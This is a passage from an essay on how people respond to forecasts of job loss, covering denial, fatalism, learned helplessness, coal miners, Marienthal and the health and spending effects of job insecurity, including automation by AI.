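Avoidance should be less tempting when the forecast is about a person's job, because early knowledge is more useful there, and it is also harder to keep up. A person at risk of Huntington's can decline one test and hear no more about it, but Denise can put off reading about transcription software only until her hospital installs the next version.

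### Group loyalty, faith in the system and unwelcome solutions

Some people deny a forecast to protect their standing in a group. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that opinions about risk often serve as signs of group membership. One person's view of climate change has no measurable effect on the climate, so being wrong does that person almost no harm, but disagreeing with friends or a congregation can do a great deal. People in this position have good reason to argue themselves into the group's view, a process Kahan calls identity-protective cognition. Education may not prevent it. In 2012 Kahan and his colleagues reported that Americans with the strongest scientific and mathematical skills were the most polarised about the dangers of climate change.

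Santos and Feygina (2020) review Kahan's theory together with several related ones, including system justification, the wish to see one's society as fair and well run. This wish makes it hard to accept that the society's normal workings are doing serious harm. Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith (2010) measured it by asking whether people agreed with statements such as "Most policies serve the greater good". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind of the Climate Change Skeptic*, people who agreed more were more inclined to deny environmental problems. Their scores accounted for part of the gap in denial between conservatives and liberals, and between men and women.

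Those results are correlations, but a later experiment supports them. In *Effects of System-Sanctioned Framing on Climate Awareness and Environmental Action*, Mason, Vlasceanu and Jost (2024) presented environmental measures as patriotic. In the United States this raised belief in climate change on both the left and the right, though results in other countries were mixed. A worker who trusts that her society rewards skill and loyalty might resist a forecast of obsolescence for the same reason, but the experiment was not about work.

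People may also deny or play down a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, had Republicans and Democrats read that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, followed by a proposed remedy. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. But people who favoured gun control played down violent break-ins when the proposed answer was looser gun laws.

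The experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants, so each of those two percentages probably describes a few dozen people. If the effect is real, it matters for forecasts about work, which usually come with advice. Someone who hears "your trade is finished, so leave town and learn to code" may reject the forecast because she dislikes the advice.

### Disagreement without a motive

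People can also disagree widely about a forecast without any motive to believe one thing over another. Suppose Denise and her colleague Ruth read the same forecast that their occupation will collapse, and both think such a forecast is four times as likely when a collapse is coming as when it isn't. Denise starts out thinking a collapse is 50% likely and should move to 80%. Ruth, whose department has just hired two people, starts at 10% and should move to about 31%. The gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 49, though neither has made a mistake.

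If more forecasts of the same quality arrive independently, the gap between Denise and Ruth should narrow, with Denise at 98% and Ruth at 88% after three. But distrust can keep a disagreement going indefinitely. If Ruth thinks that the forecasters sell transcription software and would predict a collapse whatever the truth, she should stay at 10% however many forecasts she reads.

Distrust might also account for Campbell and Kay's result. Republicans may reasonably trust a warning less when it comes with a carbon tax, because the tax suggests who probably wrote it. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that most Republicans believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats, and that members of both parties supported policies from their own side. Part of what looks like denial of the science may be party loyalty.

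*A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested whether people deny climate change to excuse their own selfishness. Among 4,000 US adults, one group could only divide a $20 donation between two climate organisations, while the other could keep the money. If people do use denial as an excuse, the second group should have become more sceptical. Nearly half of that group kept the money, but the group as a whole was no more sceptical than the first. This counts against denial as an excuse for selfishness, though not against Kahan's theory. The University of Bonn (2024) suggests that, for some people, rejecting climate change may be part of their political identity.

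Kahan's theory doesn't easily explain another result. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) found that telling people how many climate scientists agree slightly raised belief in climate change. The message worked better among people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists, who should have resisted it most if they were protecting an identity. Many of them probably hadn't known the figure, just as most of the German workers hadn't known how automatable their occupations were.

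The reply that people start from different beliefs has a weakness, however. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker accept that rational people can do so and "agree to disagree", but they point out that a theory which allows any starting belief predicts very little. It needs to explain where those beliefs come from. For a public question like climate change, trust and lack of information probably explain more than the literature on motives suggests, although *The political psychology of climate denial* (2026) still explains denial mainly by psychological motives. A forecast about one's own livelihood is much more frightening, so comfort is a more plausible motive for denying it.

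### When denial pays

In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, people enjoy expecting a good future but make worse decisions when their expectations are wrong. Their beliefs settle at the level of optimism that gives them the most happiness over their lifetime. They don't choose this level deliberately, and they can't see that they are biased. A little optimism does little harm, because slightly wrong beliefs usually lead to nearly right decisions. Greater optimism does more harm, so the theory predicts that beliefs will be more accurate when a mistake would be more serious.

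A simple version can be worked out by hand. Suppose that believing her job is safe is worth 10 to a worker in peace of mind. If she accepts the forecast, she loses that comfort but can retrain. Retraining costs 8, and it yields 50 if her job goes and the retraining works:

gain from accepting = (chance the job goes × chance retraining works × 50) − 8

Suppose a worker has a 60% chance of losing their job, successful retraining would be worth 50 if that happened, retraining costs 8, and the comfort of denial is worth 10. If retraining works 30% of the time, its expected gain is 0.6 × 0.3 × 50 − 8 = 1, so denial is the better choice. If retraining works 80% of the time, the gain is 16 and acceptance is better. The two are equal when retraining works 60% of the time.

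A more alarming forecast may not help. If retraining works only 30% of the time, even complete certainty that the job will go raises the gain from acceptance to just 7, which is still less than 10. A better retraining course would make acceptance worthwhile for this worker, but no forecast would, however credible. The extended parallel process model, in which frightened people who see no effective response turn to controlling their fear, leads to much the same advice.

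The model leaves out the comfort of having a plan. A worker who enrols on a good course may sleep better than one who suspects the worst and avoids thinking about it, in which case accepting the forecast lowers her happiness by less than 10. The model also counts only the worker's own happiness, though her children may depend on her wages in ten years' time, and they get no comfort from her belief.

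### Coal miners in Appalachia

Coal miners in the eastern United States provide a rough test. Volcovici (2017), in *Awaiting Trump’s coal comeback, miners reject retraining*, reported for Reuters on a region that had lost about 33,500 mining jobs since 2011. County officials and recruiters said that some federal retraining programmes were nearly full in the parts of West Virginia and Kentucky where the coal had run out. Participation was about 50% in southern Virginia and below 20% in southern Pennsylvania, which still had plenty of coal and a few mines that were hiring.

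The model can produce this pattern. Suppose retraining works half the time everywhere. A miner with a 95% chance of never mining again would gain about 16 by accepting the forecast, so he retrains. A miner with a 50% chance would gain only 4.5, so he is better off keeping the comfort of denial. Brunnermeier and Parker also assume that people can exaggerate the chance of a possible event but cannot believe in an impossible one, so a miner living beside an exhausted seam cannot believe that mining there will return. The director of economic development in Greene County, Pennsylvania, said, "Part of our problem is we still have coal."

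This is weak evidence for the model. The participation rates come from officials and recruiters, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. The areas surely differed in other ways, such as what other work was available. The figures for Pennsylvania also vary. Ami Gatts, who ran the retraining effort in the southwest of the state, told Reuters that 120 people had signed up, against a target of 700. In The Allegheny Front's *Buoyed by Trump, Some Miners Are Sticking with Coal*, apparently from the same year, she gave 220 out of 750, perhaps for a different date or area.

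The miners also had reasons to turn down retraining that involved no self-deception. They told Reuters that mining paid well, that they would have no income while they trained, and that nobody could guarantee them a job afterwards. Gatts said many could not afford to go without a paycheck. For a miner with a mortgage, retraining might cost 20 rather than 8, and he would then turn it down even if he fully believed the forecast.

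The miners' refusals to retrain also reinforced one another. Few companies would move to the area without a trained workforce, and miners did not want to train for jobs that weren't there. Whether retraining worked for one miner therefore depended partly on how many others had done it. If miners expected one another to wait for coal to recover, it made sense for each to wait too, and hoping for a comeback made the wait easier.

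In 2017 the optimists had some evidence on their side. US coal employment, which had fallen from 90,000 in 2012 to 50,000 in 2016, rose by about 2,000. A new mine in Pennsylvania was creating about 70 jobs, and another was expanding. But most of the new demand was for coal to make steel abroad, and some analysts thought that demand would not last. The expanding mine was hiring contract workers at about $13 an hour, half the starting wage of a union miner.

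Coal jobs did not come back. Employment stayed a little above 50,000 until 2019, fell during the pandemic, and was around 40,000 in the mid-2020s. Some miners who turned down retraining in 2017 are presumably still mining, and they may have been right to turn it down. But one man who took a mining course that year told Reuters that coal could offer a good career for the next fifty years, and the industry lost about a fifth of its jobs in less than ten years.

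### How to tell denial from justified doubt

Low enrolment in Greene County might reflect denial, reasonable doubt or a lack of savings, and the figures alone can't distinguish them. A more useful test is to ask people what evidence would change their minds, then see whether they respond when it comes.

When people say what would convince them that their jobs are disappearing, they should include a date. A miner in 2017 could have said that he would take a retraining course if no mine in the county was hiring at union wages by the end of 2018. If he said only that mining was coming back, with no deadline, nothing could prove him wrong. His own mine closing would be a clear test, but by then hundreds of others would be looking for work too.

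Elton Reha left mining after an injury and took a job with a lawn care company. The Allegheny Front reports that he had watched three relatives lose their mining jobs while the companies kept promising "We'll get you back". He took the broken promises as evidence that the industry had changed. His injury had already forced him out, but the promises affected what he believed about going back.

People can take a forecast seriously without accepting it. Ruth raised her estimate of a collapse from 10% to 31% after one forecast and still thought it unlikely, which was reasonable. Not changing her estimate at all would be more suspicious, unless she had grounds to distrust the source. She should then be equally wary of sources she likes. If she ignores software companies because they profit from alarming forecasts, she should also discount her manager's assurance that every job is safe, since the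 manager doesn't want staff to leave.

People in implicatory denial already accept the forecast, so it is better to ask what would have to happen before they acted than what would change their minds. Suppose Denise says she will enrol on a course if the number of reports her department types has halved by next June. If it has halved by then, but she decides that June is always quiet and she should wait until autumn, she is probably in denial.

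## Fatalism and the belief that nothing can be done

Some people do nothing about a forecast because they believe it completely. Suppose Denise stops arguing and accepts that her hospital will employ no transcriptionists after 2030. She might then hold any of three beliefs that are easy to run together:

- Certainty: the outcome will happen.
- Powerlessness: nothing I do will change whether it happens.
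- Futility: nothing I do will reduce what I lose when it happens.

Fatalists believe both that they can't prevent their obsolescence and that preparing for it is useless. But preparing can still help when a layoff is certain, and certainty often gives people a better reason to prepare. Suppose a course costs $5,000, and in the year after a layoff Denise would earn $15,000 more with it than without it. If she puts the chance of a layoff at 20%, the course is worth an expected $3,000 in that year, less than it costs. If she is certain of the layoff, it is worth $15,000.

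Powerlessness can also be true of Denise alone and false of all the hospital's transcriptionists together.

### Learned helplessness

Psychologists' best-known explanation of giving up comes from experiments on dogs. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) strapped 16 dogs into a hammock and gave each one 64 electric shocks. Eight could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other eight got shocks of matching length, but their panels did nothing. A third group of eight got no shocks. A day later, each dog went into a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle for ten trials. In each trial, the lights dimmed, a shock came through the floor ten seconds later, and the dog could end it by jumping the barrier. Six of the eight dogs with useless panels failed to escape in at least nine trials. Only one of the unshocked dogs and none of the dogs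 with working panels did that badly.

Since both shocked groups had felt the same shocks, pain alone could not explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. An animal has control over an outcome when

P(outcome | it acts) ≠ P(outcome | it does not act)

For the dogs with useless panels, the shock was equally likely to end whether or not they pressed. On this theory, they expected the same in the box and so had no reason to try to escape. In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to jump the barrier before they were given inescapable shocks in the hammock. They escaped normally afterwards, and while in the hammock they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without that earlier training.

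Hiroto (1974) found the same effect in people, using loud noise that some of them could not turn off. Participants did worse if they thought the task was a matter of chance. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) showed that helplessness could carry over between quite different tasks. People who had faced unsolvable problems were worse at escaping noise, and people who had faced inescapable noise were worse at solving anagrams.

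In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals learn when they can control it. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, which comes mostly from male rats. Prolonged shock strongly activates a group of serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which suppress escape and increase fear. If the rat discovers that turning a wheel stops the shock, its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. The experience also changes how the prefrontal cortex responds to later shocks, which protects the rat from their effects. When researchers activated the brainstem cells with drugs, without any shock, the rats became just as passive.

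The revision solves an old puzzle. Helplessness usually wore off within two or three days, which is strange if the animals had learned a general lesson about the world. It makes more sense if their brainstem cells had become oversensitive for a while. (Five of the six helpless dogs were still failing a week later, but by then they had also spent ten trials failing in the box.)

The two versions suggest different remedies. If people have to learn helplessness, sparing them discouraging experiences might be enough, but if passivity is the default, they need to experience their own actions working. *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) had already found that repeatedly forcing helpless dogs to make the escape response relieved their passivity. Passing a short first module would probably help Denise more than being told that retraining works.

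The analogy is limited because Denise has only read a forecast, whereas the dogs had felt 64 shocks. The dogs could also have escaped by jumping the barrier, but a worker is sometimes right that nothing can be done.

### What happened in Marienthal

Marienthal, a village about twenty miles from Vienna, grew up around a textile mill that closed in 1929. More than two years later, a team of psychologists arrived to see how people were living. In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel sorted the hundred neediest families into four types and estimated how common each type was in the whole village.

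| Type | What the team saw | Share of the 100 neediest families | Estimated share of all families | Average monthly income (schillings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | Orderly home, plans, still looking for work | 16% | 23% | 34 |
| Resigned | Orderly home, children cared for, no plans or hopes | 48% | 70% | 30 |
| In despair | Orderly home, depression, no further attempts to find work | 11% | 2% | 25 |
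| Apathetic | Neglected home and children, no effort of any kind | 25% | 5% | 19 |

(The incomes are adjusted for family size.)

The resigned families expected no improvement and thought they could do nothing to improve things themselves. But they still softened the loss by budgeting carefully, growing vegetables and cutting up adults' clothes to make children's. They had stopped planning more than a few weeks ahead. Only 15 of the 57 people whose life stories the team recorded had any plans, and only one of the 15 had acted on them. Full fatalism, in which people stop trying even to limit the damage, was common only among the apathetic families, who made up about one family in twenty.

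One man in the "despair" group wrote 130 job applications in his first year without work and got no replies. When the team met him, he had stopped applying and was spending half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating. Applying seemed to make no difference to his chance of a job, which is the condition that made the dogs give up. Yet the village did have a few ways out. Some foremen could still have found work in Romania, but almost nobody would go, partly because families who had tried France had done badly there.

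Attitudes closely followed income. Poverty probably wore people down more than low spirits made them poor, because relief rules that had little to do with anyone's mood set most families' incomes. The influence may run both ways in some cases. For example, one apathetic family had no relief partly because the husband had never worked regularly.

By the time the team arrived, the village had also lost many of its most energetic people. Sixty had emigrated since 1930, 47 of them under forty. Jahoda and colleagues' figures therefore probably overstate how common resignation is after such a closure. And because the team saw only the aftermath, the study cannot show how people would have responded to a forecast of the closure or coped with the wait.

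Jahoda went back in late 1933. The new authoritarian government was pushing unemployed people into a work scheme, which she supported even though she opposed the regime. "Only the provision of any work could counter the resignation," she wrote. The revised theory of helplessness would recommend something close to this.

In January 1988 Chrysler announced that it would close its assembly plant in Kenosha, Wisconsin, later that year. Kathryn Marie Dudley's ethnography *The End of the Line* (1994) describes how many middle-class residents saw the closure as part of an economic change that nobody could have stopped, while many car workers saw it as a broken promise. It is easier to call a loss inevitable when somebody else is losing the job. Protests did not save the plant, but Chrysler promised the workers a trust fund, so fighting the closure was worth something.

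### How many people think it is too late for the climate

Estimates of climate fatalism depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026), 25% of adults across 31 countries agreed that climate change is beyond our control and it is too late to do anything about it, while 48% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 17% in Britain and Canada to 62% in India, and was 21% in the United States. But in YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, only 9% of Americans thought it was already too late to avoid the worst effects.

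The Ipsos statement combines the belief that people are powerless with the belief that acting is pointless. An Indian farmer who digs a pond because he thinks nobody can stop the droughts could reasonably agree with the first belief. India's high figure may also partly reflect a habit of agreeing with survey statements, which varies between countries.

The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025) found that 60% of Americans disagreed that it was too late to do anything about global warming. On a separate question, 55% disagreed that one person's actions make no difference. The other 40% on the first question include people who were unsure, so they should not all be counted as fatalists.

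People also overestimate how many others have given up. *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* (Ross) surveyed 1,431 Canadians in 2025. Only 11–12% believed that climate action no longer matters, but on average respondents guessed that 42% did. This mistake could do harm, since people who think four in ten of their neighbours have given up will expect less from a campaign that needs those neighbours' help.

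### Whether fatalism causes inaction

In two sets of surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, fatalists, who believed climate change was unstoppable, were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address it. People who saw climate change as dangerous were generally more willing to act, but this link was weaker among fatalists.

This result is unsurprising, because most of the actions in these surveys were meant to limit climate change. A person who thinks warming is unstoppable has little reason to pay to stop it, though she may still have good reason to insure her house. *Prioritizing adaptation and mitigation in the climate movement*, a study of people who joined the global climate strike in 2019, cites earlier research linking a loss of hope in preventing dangerous warming to a greater focus on preparing for it. Strikers are an unusual group,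 because people who have given up altogether are unlikely to march. *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, an interview study in Poland, describes people who thought many of the consequences of climate change were inevitable but kept finding reasons for hope.

The surveys cannot show whether the fatalism or the inaction came first. Someone who dislikes giving up her car may decide afterwards that it is too late to matter. Stoetzer and Zimmermann found no sign that people deny climate change to excuse their selfishness, but they tested scepticism about the science, and "it's too late" might serve as a better excuse. Poverty or distrust of governments might also produce both the belief and the inaction, and statistical controls can adjust only for the causes that researchers measured.

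Reading a few alarming messages about climate change does not seem to make people fatalistic. In two experiments with 154 and 368 participants, *Climate Change Doom Communication From a Fear Appeal Perspective* found that high-threat messages produced no more avoidance or denial than low-threat ones, and no greater intention to act. In *Fanning the flames or burning out?*, people who read threatening climate stories three days in a row stayed frightened, but the stories had no consistent effect on their hope.

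Years of reading gloomy articles might make people fatalistic. Ross found that climate doomers were concentrated among heavy social media users and made up as many as 37% of users on Bluesky. Either people picked up the belief on social media or they went there to find others who shared it. According to an article in Scientific American, gloomy messages made people more likely to share climate information but did not change their support for policies. If gloomy messages spread widely, people will see many of them even when few believe them, which may be one reason Canadians overestimate the number of doomers.

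There is much better evidence that experiencing failure causes passivity than that reading forecasts does. Hiroto and Seligman chose which participants got unsolvable problems, so a prior lack of effort cannot explain why those participants did worse afterwards. A man in Marienthal gave up after 130 unanswered job applications, and an article saying there were no jobs probably would not have stopped him at the first. By the same reasoning, a worker who has failed two courses is at greater risk of fatalism than one who has read ten bleak forecasts.

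### People who expect advanced AI to arrive whatever happens

Most Americans expect AI to overtake them. In autumn 2025, the consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). In the survey, 75% thought that AI matching skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks would be developed, and only 15% thought that something would prevent it. For AI far better than the best humans, the figures were 67% and 23%.

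Certainty did not seem to lead straight to fatalism in this sample. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. The people who knew most about what AI could already do were the most likely to expect expert-level AI, at 86% compared with 59% of those who knew least, and they also wanted stronger regulation.

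These results support only cautious conclusions. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and respondents read about critics' warnings before they answered. A person can also expect companies to build something and still think that someone could stop them. Saying in a survey that one supports a pause takes little effort, so a person might do it and still think it pointless to write to her senator.

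An even more worried group showed little sign of fatalism. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Yet the share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 93% to 96%. The audience chose to come, and Soares co-wrote the book. The risk estimate was conditional on AI development going ahead unimpeded, so someone could answer 70% and still believe that governments could prevent the outcome, which an unconditional prediction would seem to rule out.

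Some workers see the claim that AI is inevitable as a way for employers to get what they want. *Resisting AI Solutionism through Workplace Collective Action* (Zheng, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition of librarians, lecturers, other staff and students at the University of Michigan that has organised since autumn 2024 against the idea that the university has to adopt AI. *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work* (Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon, 2025) also argues that AI is not inevitable and that workers can resist it. This argument is stronger for a single workplace, since a university can decide not to buy a chatbot, than for AI in general, since one university's refusal does not stop anyone else from building it. A librarian can consistently think that AI will transform her profession and that her own library should introduce it slowly.

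No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling workers that AI is inevitable makes them less willing to prepare or organise. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of about 7,000 Canadian workers between 2023 and 2025. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI were more aware that automation was relevant to them, but did not feel more threatened by it. How threatened they felt depended more on whether their working conditions had given them a sense of control. A sense of control could help workers prepare, or it could leave them calm about a layoff they cannot prevent.

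## The effects of waiting for a predicted loss

A forecast can harm people before the loss it predicts, even if that loss never comes. A transcriptionist who believes that software will take over her job by 2030 may spend the four years before then sleeping badly and putting off buying a new car.

Probst and Jiang (2016), in *Mitigating Physiological Responses to Layoff Threat*, distinguish two conditions that involve waiting. In anticipated job loss, a worker has notice that her job will end on a set date. In job insecurity, she thinks her job is at risk but doesn't know whether or when she will lose it. A forecast of obsolescence usually leads to job insecurity, while a closure announcement leads to anticipated job loss.

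### Two closing factories

Cobb and Kasl (1977), in *Termination*, followed 100 married men who lost their jobs when two American plants closed in the 1960s. One plant made paint in a large city, and the other made shop display fixtures in a town of fewer than 3,000 people. The men had worked at their plant for 17 years on average. Nurses visited them at home about six weeks before the closure and about six weeks, six months, one year and two years after it. They took blood and urine samples, asked about mood and money, and had each man keep a two-week health diary. For comparison, the nurses also visited 74 men in similar jobs at four workplaces that were not under threat.

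The diaries gave the clearest result. Six weeks before the closure, the number of days the men recorded feeling unwell was 0.44 standard deviations above the level expected from the season and the comparison group. Six weeks after the closure, it was 0.44 below that level, although more of the men were out of work then than at any other visit. It rose to 0.36 above at six months, when many were settling into new jobs, and was 0.55 below after two years. Younger men at the paint factory complained most before the closure, probably because more of them still had children at home.

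However, Cobb and Kasl found no rise in depression or anxiety during the wait. Anxiety was higher later, among the men who were unemployed longest. Before the closure, the men's urine contained more adrenaline and noradrenaline, especially if they drank coffee, and their blood contained more uric acid, which can cause gout. Cobb and Kasl thought a larger study might have found more heart disease, but they reported elsewhere that the men's overall cardiovascular risk never exceeded the comparison group's.

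No nurse could visit the men before they knew about the closure, so the study has a gap at the beginning. The paint factory's workers heard the news in November 1963, nearly two years before the layoffs, and some had probably got over the worst of the shock by the first visit. The comparison group was also about three years older and had more heart problems (53% against 34%), which could have hidden some of the harm. Cobb and Kasl felt that their statistics understated the suffering they had seen in the men's homes.

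They also had the impression that seven men who resigned from the paint factory when it suited them did better than those who stayed for severance pay. Those seven may simply have had better offers.

### Civil servants awaiting privatisation

British researchers filled the gap by luck. The Whitehall II study began collecting health data on London civil servants in 20 departments in 1985, and the government later decided to privatise one of them, the Property Services Agency, which looked after public buildings. Jane Ferrie and her colleagues (1995) therefore had answers that 666 of its staff gave before and during the threat, and could compare the changes with those in the other 19 departments.

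The agency's staff reported worsening health, relative to staff in other departments, while they were still in their old jobs. Their smoking, drinking and other habits changed in much the same way as those of other staff, so changes in habits are an unlikely explanation. Most research on job insecurity has the problem that anxious people are more likely to report both that their jobs are at risk and that they feel ill. This study avoids that problem because the government did not choose the agency based on how anxious its staff were.

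Most of the measures were self-reported, though, and staff who resented the sale may have described their health as worse than it was. Privatisation is also a milder prospect than obsolescence, because the buildings still need people to look after them.

### Is the wait as bad as unemployment?

After the sale, Ferrie compared former agency staff in insecure jobs with those who were unemployed. Men in insecure jobs averaged 2.63 on a questionnaire about psychological distress, and unemployed men averaged 2.29. Kim and von dem Knesebeck (2015) include her results in their review, *Is an insecure job better for health than having no job*.

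Across 13 studies, Kim and von dem Knesebeck found 24 comparisons of job insecurity and unemployment. Each was significantly linked to worse health in 16 of them. Counting significant results is a crude way to compare the two, because a large study can detect a trivial effect and a small one can miss a serious effect. The pattern also varied with the health outcome. In an American study of about 25,000 people, the unemployed had 2.26 times the odds of dying, while insecure workers had no higher odds than anyone else.

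The same two researchers and their colleagues later pooled studies that followed people over time (Hannerz, Burr et al., 2022, *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health*). They report that job insecurity raised the odds of later depressive symptoms by 29% and unemployment raised them by 19%. The margins of error overlap, so this does not show that insecurity is worse. Hannerz and colleagues also point out that some of the studies measured insecurity by asking people how much they worried. Worry is already a symptom of distress, so it is not surprising that it predicts more distress.

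Who chooses to answer can also skew the results of a small survey. In *Consequences of Job Insecurity on the Psychological and Physical Health*, 35 of 36 Greek university employees at risk of redundancy counted as having an anxiety disorder. But only 37% of the staff approached took part, and the most distressed may have been the most likely to respond.

Comparing each person with herself at other times helps separate the effects of job insecurity from those of an anxious temperament. *Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity* (Mikucka, Arránz Becker and Wolf, 2025) made this comparison for 12,624 Germans, using surveys from 2002 to 2020. On a mental health scale from 0 to 100, people scored 1.92 points lower than usual when they were worried about their job security and 4.62 points lower when they were unemployed. Their physical health scores were 1.57 and 3.18 points lower,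 respectively. By this measure unemployment is about twice as bad as insecurity, but neither effect is large, since people's mental health scores typically differ by about 15 points.

But far more people worry than lose their jobs. Respondents were worried in 39% of the observations and unemployed in 5%. If the estimates are causal, worry cost the German workforce roughly three times as much mental health as unemployment did:

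(0.39 × 1.92) ÷ (0.05 × 4.62) ≈ 3

People also recovered only partly. After four years of worry, their mental health stayed about 1.3 points lower even once the worry had ended. Each further year of worry added less damage than the one before.

Comparing the same people over time controls for a lifelong anxious temperament, but not for temporary troubles. Someone whose marriage is failing, for example, may become gloomier about both her job and her health. Hannerz and colleagues used Danish survey answers to find out who was employed, but took health outcomes from national prescription and hospital records. They followed about 10,000 people on fixed-term contracts and about 8,000 unemployed people for up to five years, expecting the first group to do better. Both groups collected prescriptions for psychiatric drugs at practically the same rate (a ratio of 0.98). The study included nobody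 with a permanent job, so it cannot show that fixed-term contracts harm health. A Finnish study of 107,828 public employees did include permanent staff, and found that fixed-term employees took no more sick leave for depression than they did.

Waiting to lose a job probably harms people's health, but according to the better evidence, it harms each person less than unemployment does. The claim that the two are equally harmful depends heavily on studies in which worry is both the cause and part of the effect.

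The stress of waiting may also have some use. In the closing factories, men with more noradrenaline in their urine before the closure tended to find work sooner. Probst and Jiang asked 84 students to imagine receiving a layoff notice and then write for five minutes, either about their feelings or about a plan for finding work. Those who wrote about their feelings calmed down more, as measured by skin sweat. An imagined layoff is weak evidence about real ones, but Probst and Jiang also describe a small 1994 trial with professionals who had lost their jobs. Eight months after a week of daily writing, 53% of those who had written about their feelings had full-time work, compared with 24% of those who had written about their job search, though the first group had not searched any harder.

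### Productivity after a closure announcement

In several factories, output per worker rose between the announcement of a closure and the last day. The Swedish researchers Magnus Hansson and Rune Wigblad call this the closedown effect.

*Pyrrhic victories* (2006) attributes the rise in productivity before a plant closes mainly to managers losing interest in controlling it. Workers then have more freedom to organise the work themselves, and they often know how to do it better. Other explanations are that workers hope to reverse the decision, want to prove it wrong, or want a good reference. A long notice period probably helps, because workers need time to take over running the plant.

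Part of the rise may be arithmetic. Suppose a plant with 100 workers makes 1,000 units a day, and ten of those workers train recruits and develop new products. A closing plant no longer needs that work. If those ten leave and output stays the same, output per worker goes from 10 to 11.1, an 11% rise, although nobody is working harder. The evidence also consists mostly of case studies, and a researcher is more likely to write about a closing factory that broke its production record than about one where workers slowed down.

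Hans De Witte, a psychologist who has studied job insecurity for decades, told Fortune that there is "massive empirical evidence" against the idea that frightened employees work harder (Zillman, 2026, *Fewer than 1 in 4 workers feel their job is safe*). He thinks fear makes people work worse, and argues that workers withdraw effort when an employer breaks the promise that good work will be rewarded. Mindy Shoss adds that threatened people play it safe and put effort into looking busy, so threatening them is a bad way to get them to experiment with AI.

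The evidence for this is fairly consistent, but the effects on performance can be small. In one study in *The Long Reach of Unemployment* (2025), insecurity had a correlation of −0.15 with later task performance, so it accounted for about 2% of the differences in performance between workers. Its correlations with lapses of attention (0.37) and poor sleep (0.39) were stronger.

De Witte's argument about broken promises should apply at least as much to a closing factory, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The certainty of a closure may also matter, because a worker who knows the date no longer has to impress anyone or guess who will be next, while Denise still has to do both. If so, an employer cannot expect a closedown effect from telling staff that AI might replace them at some point.

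### Misconduct among people who fear for their occupation

The psychologist Tahira Probst led a 2026 study of the fear that an entire occupation will disappear. As 张 (2026) reports in *AI与人*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Probst and her Italian and Belgian colleagues surveyed workers in 18 industries and used an existing index to rank the industries by how many of their tasks AI could take over. Finance and insurance ranked highest, and farming and forestry lowest.

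Workers who feared for their occupation were more likely to show moral disengagement, meaning they excused behaviour they would normally think wrong. They also admitted to more counterproductive behaviour, such as arriving late or browsing unrelated websites. Probst argues that people who think their occupation is finished come to see cutting corners as self-protection, or as compensation for unfair treatment. The link between this fear and moral disengagement was strong in finance and insurance and weak in forestry and construction.

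A survey like this cannot show whether the worry or the misconduct came first, since people who already come in late have good reason to worry about their future. The 18 industries also differ in many ways besides AI. For example, browsing the web is easier at an insurance desk than in forestry work, although that would not explain a stronger link with moral disengagement.

Zillman cites a survey of 39,000 workers in 36 countries, in which knowledge workers in finance and insurance were the most confident that their jobs were safe, at 39%. Fear for one's occupation may be fairly rare among insurance workers and still have more effect on those who feel it, perhaps because they have more reason for it.

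### Spending less in advance

People who expect to lose their income also start to spend less. Economists give two reasons, and the first, a drop in expected lifetime income, can be much weaker than the second. Suppose Denise earns $40,000 and thinks there is a 20% chance that she will be laid off in two years. A layoff would cost her half a year's pay ($20,000) and then $8,000 a year for ten years, or $100,000 in total. Her expected loss is 20% of that, or $20,000. Spread over the thirty more years she expects to live, this means spending about $670 a year less, which is under 2% of her pay.

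But Denise has no savings, and nobody will lend to her once she is out of work. To be sure of getting through those six months, she would have to save $10,000, a quarter of her pay, in each of the next two years. Few people on her wage could save that much, but this kind of saving, which economists call precautionary saving, explains why a modest risk can lead to a large cut in spending.

Hartley and colleagues found that American workers put their risk of losing their job to AI within two years at 20% on average. They cite several studies in which workers changed their spending ahead of a layoff. In one, Nathaniel Hendren (2017) found that American households spent less once they learned that a job loss was likely, and that spouses took on more work. The people in these studies often had good reasons of their own to expect the loss, such as a struggling employer. A worker who has only read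 a forecast about her occupation may react less.

Saving is a sensible way for one household to adapt. If millions of households do it at once, shops and restaurants lose customers, and some of their staff lose their jobs. A forecast of mass unemployment from AI could therefore cause some unemployment even if AI replaced nobody. No one seems to have measured this effect, and it may be slight if workers' fears depend only weakly on the forecasts.

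### Climate anxiety

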